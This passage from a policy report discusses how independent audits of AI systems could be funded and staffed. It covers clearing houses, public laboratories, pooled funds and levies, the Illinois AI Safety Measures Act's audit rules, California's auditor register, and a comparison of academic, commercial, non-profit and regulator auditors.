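Ojewale, Steed and colleagues later interviewed 35 practitioners and catalogued 435 tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025). They found many tools for evaluating a system but much less help with discovering harms or getting anyone to act on a finding, so software is no longer the main shortage. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) examined whether checking AI systems could become a profession and made seven recommendations to policymakers.

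### Proposals for lasting support

If a regulator pays for each audit separately, a university has no reason to keep a team together between audits. Several proposals would provide steadier funding.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearing house that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, supervise them, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would neither choose nor directly pay their auditors, which would remove much of the pressure that Gujarat's pollution auditors faced. The clearing house would also give new auditors a way into the market.

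The fee would be opt-in, which is a serious weakness. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out, and the clearing house's income would depend on keeping developers happy enough to remain. The memo also argues that private auditors should do the testing because recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But a government that can pressure an agency could also pressure the clearing house, which would decide who may audit.

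**Public laboratories.** The US government already funds research centres that universities or non-profits run for it, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. A fellow's memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) suggests that such centres should test advanced models' hacking abilities against classified standards, with the National Security Agency keeping the final decision. The centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and can't take money from the developers they assess. The memo suggests a provisional budget of $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, pending a formal estimate from the Defense Department.

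The upper figure for a normal year would pay for more than 240 audits like the retailer's. Testing an advanced model for dangerous abilities is far harder than such an audit, so the costs don't show which is better value, but they do show that a regulator interested in hiring software doesn't need a national laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of this type at the Commerce Department, partly to improve the science of measuring AI, which would also help small audits.

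Developers could pay into a pooled fund run by an outside body. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* favours this approach, partly because it may ease competition-law concerns about rivals pooling their money. Assessors would need good security and a track record in red-teaming. These requirements are reasonable but would favour groups that already meet them, so a university starting a team might need a grant first.

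Companies can't opt out of a levy, a compulsory charge on all the companies a regulator oversees. If 500 employers that use hiring models each paid $2,000 a year, the regulator would have $1 million, enough for nearly five audits the size of the retailer's. The employers would have no say in which of them it audited. Illinois's new AI safety law includes a limited levy. The largest developers must share the state's cost of administering the law, but each still hires its own auditor. Extending the charge to cover the audits would be a fairly small legal step, though the developers would resist it.

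A levy looks like the best of these options for a regulator with steady work, because the money doesn't depend on companies' goodwill or yearly budget negotiations. The clearing house's method of assigning auditors would work well with a levy.

All of these schemes could fund the wrong audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, it says the audit duty in New York City's law on hiring tools seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour. More funding for bias audits under that law would have paid for more of the same narrow audits.

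### Who will audit the developers in Illinois?

The Illinois law will soon show whether there are enough auditors. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. The auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are the developer's documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation.

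The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although the field has no agreed standards for this work. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), published in the accounting trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, says the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

Universities would struggle to qualify as auditors. The law forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't define "financial interest". Many universities hold shares in large technology companies through their endowments, and many university AI laboratories accept company grants. A lead auditor must also sign and certify the results, and a university's insurers may object to that. The developer can forbid the auditors to take notes or remove documents, so academics would have little to publish.

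But the auditor only needs experience "employing or contracting with" experts in the safety of advanced models. An accountancy or security firm could therefore take the contract, examine the developer's internal controls and hire academics for the technical questions. Advising such a firm is probably the most realistic role for academics under this law.

The audit mostly checks whether a company has the required procedures and follows them, so a developer that faithfully follows weak procedures might get a good report. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This definition excludes discrimination and privacy leaks, which is the kind of neglect the Center for Democracy and Technology warns about.

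Regulators may not see everything the auditors write, either. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The Act does exempt unredacted reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators evidently thought the state might obtain some.

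Demand for auditors will arrive well before 2028. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. All six companies will be looking for people with rare skills at the same time. Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Very few university departments could supply a whole team by that standard.

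California is trying to organise the supply of AI auditors. A voluntary scheme under its SB 813 will certify organisations that assess AI systems, according to Senator McNerney's office. A separate law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on the register from offering or conducting the audits the law covers. Academics should check early whether the law applies to their own work, especially audits that nobody commissioned.

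Registration could also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records an estimate of $5–10 million a year to run an earlier version of the register. If 50 auditors covered all of that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, as much as a small audit costs. The final fees may be far lower, but the state should still base fees on income or exempt universities that work for regulators.

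### Which auditor for which task

| Auditor | Tasks that suit them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | New kinds of test, disputed methods, difficult one-off questions, checking another auditor's work | Slow, and the team may break up when a contract ends |
| Professional firms | Yearly checks of documents and internal controls against a settled standard | The audited organisation is usually the client |
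| Non-profit evaluators | Tests of advanced models, often inside the company and at short notice | Many depend on developers for access |
| Regulator's own staff | Choosing targets, using legal powers, repeating established tests, deciding whether to act | Low pay compared with industry, and too few specialists |

Professional firms can put 20 trained people on a job next month, which no university can. They also want rules that keep out cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells accredited AI audits asks who will audit the auditors. Both sources have a commercial interest in the answer, but a regulator that buys on price alone is still likely to get careless work.

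Non-profit evaluators such as METR probably know more about testing advanced models than any accountancy firm. Their dependence on developers varies. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would be a setback for the organisation but far from fatal. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and people into AI safety. A regulator that expects a political fight may want a second team with different funders.

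Regulators need some technical staff of their own, whichever auditor they hire. Otherwise nobody at the regulator can tell whether the auditors' question is sensible, or notice if the auditors have answered an easier one in their report. Two or three people may be enough if they have time to read the code.

A university team is a good choice for the retailer's first audit, because somebody has to design the tests and defend them. Once the team has repeated the tests on the spring version and fixed whatever went wrong, the regulator's staff could run the discrimination test themselves each year and keep the academics on a small retainer for odd results and new attacks. If the regulator then wants to check 50 other employers with the same test, it could use a professional firm, which would be quicker, as long as the regulator chooses and pays the firm and the academics recheck a random few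 of its reports.
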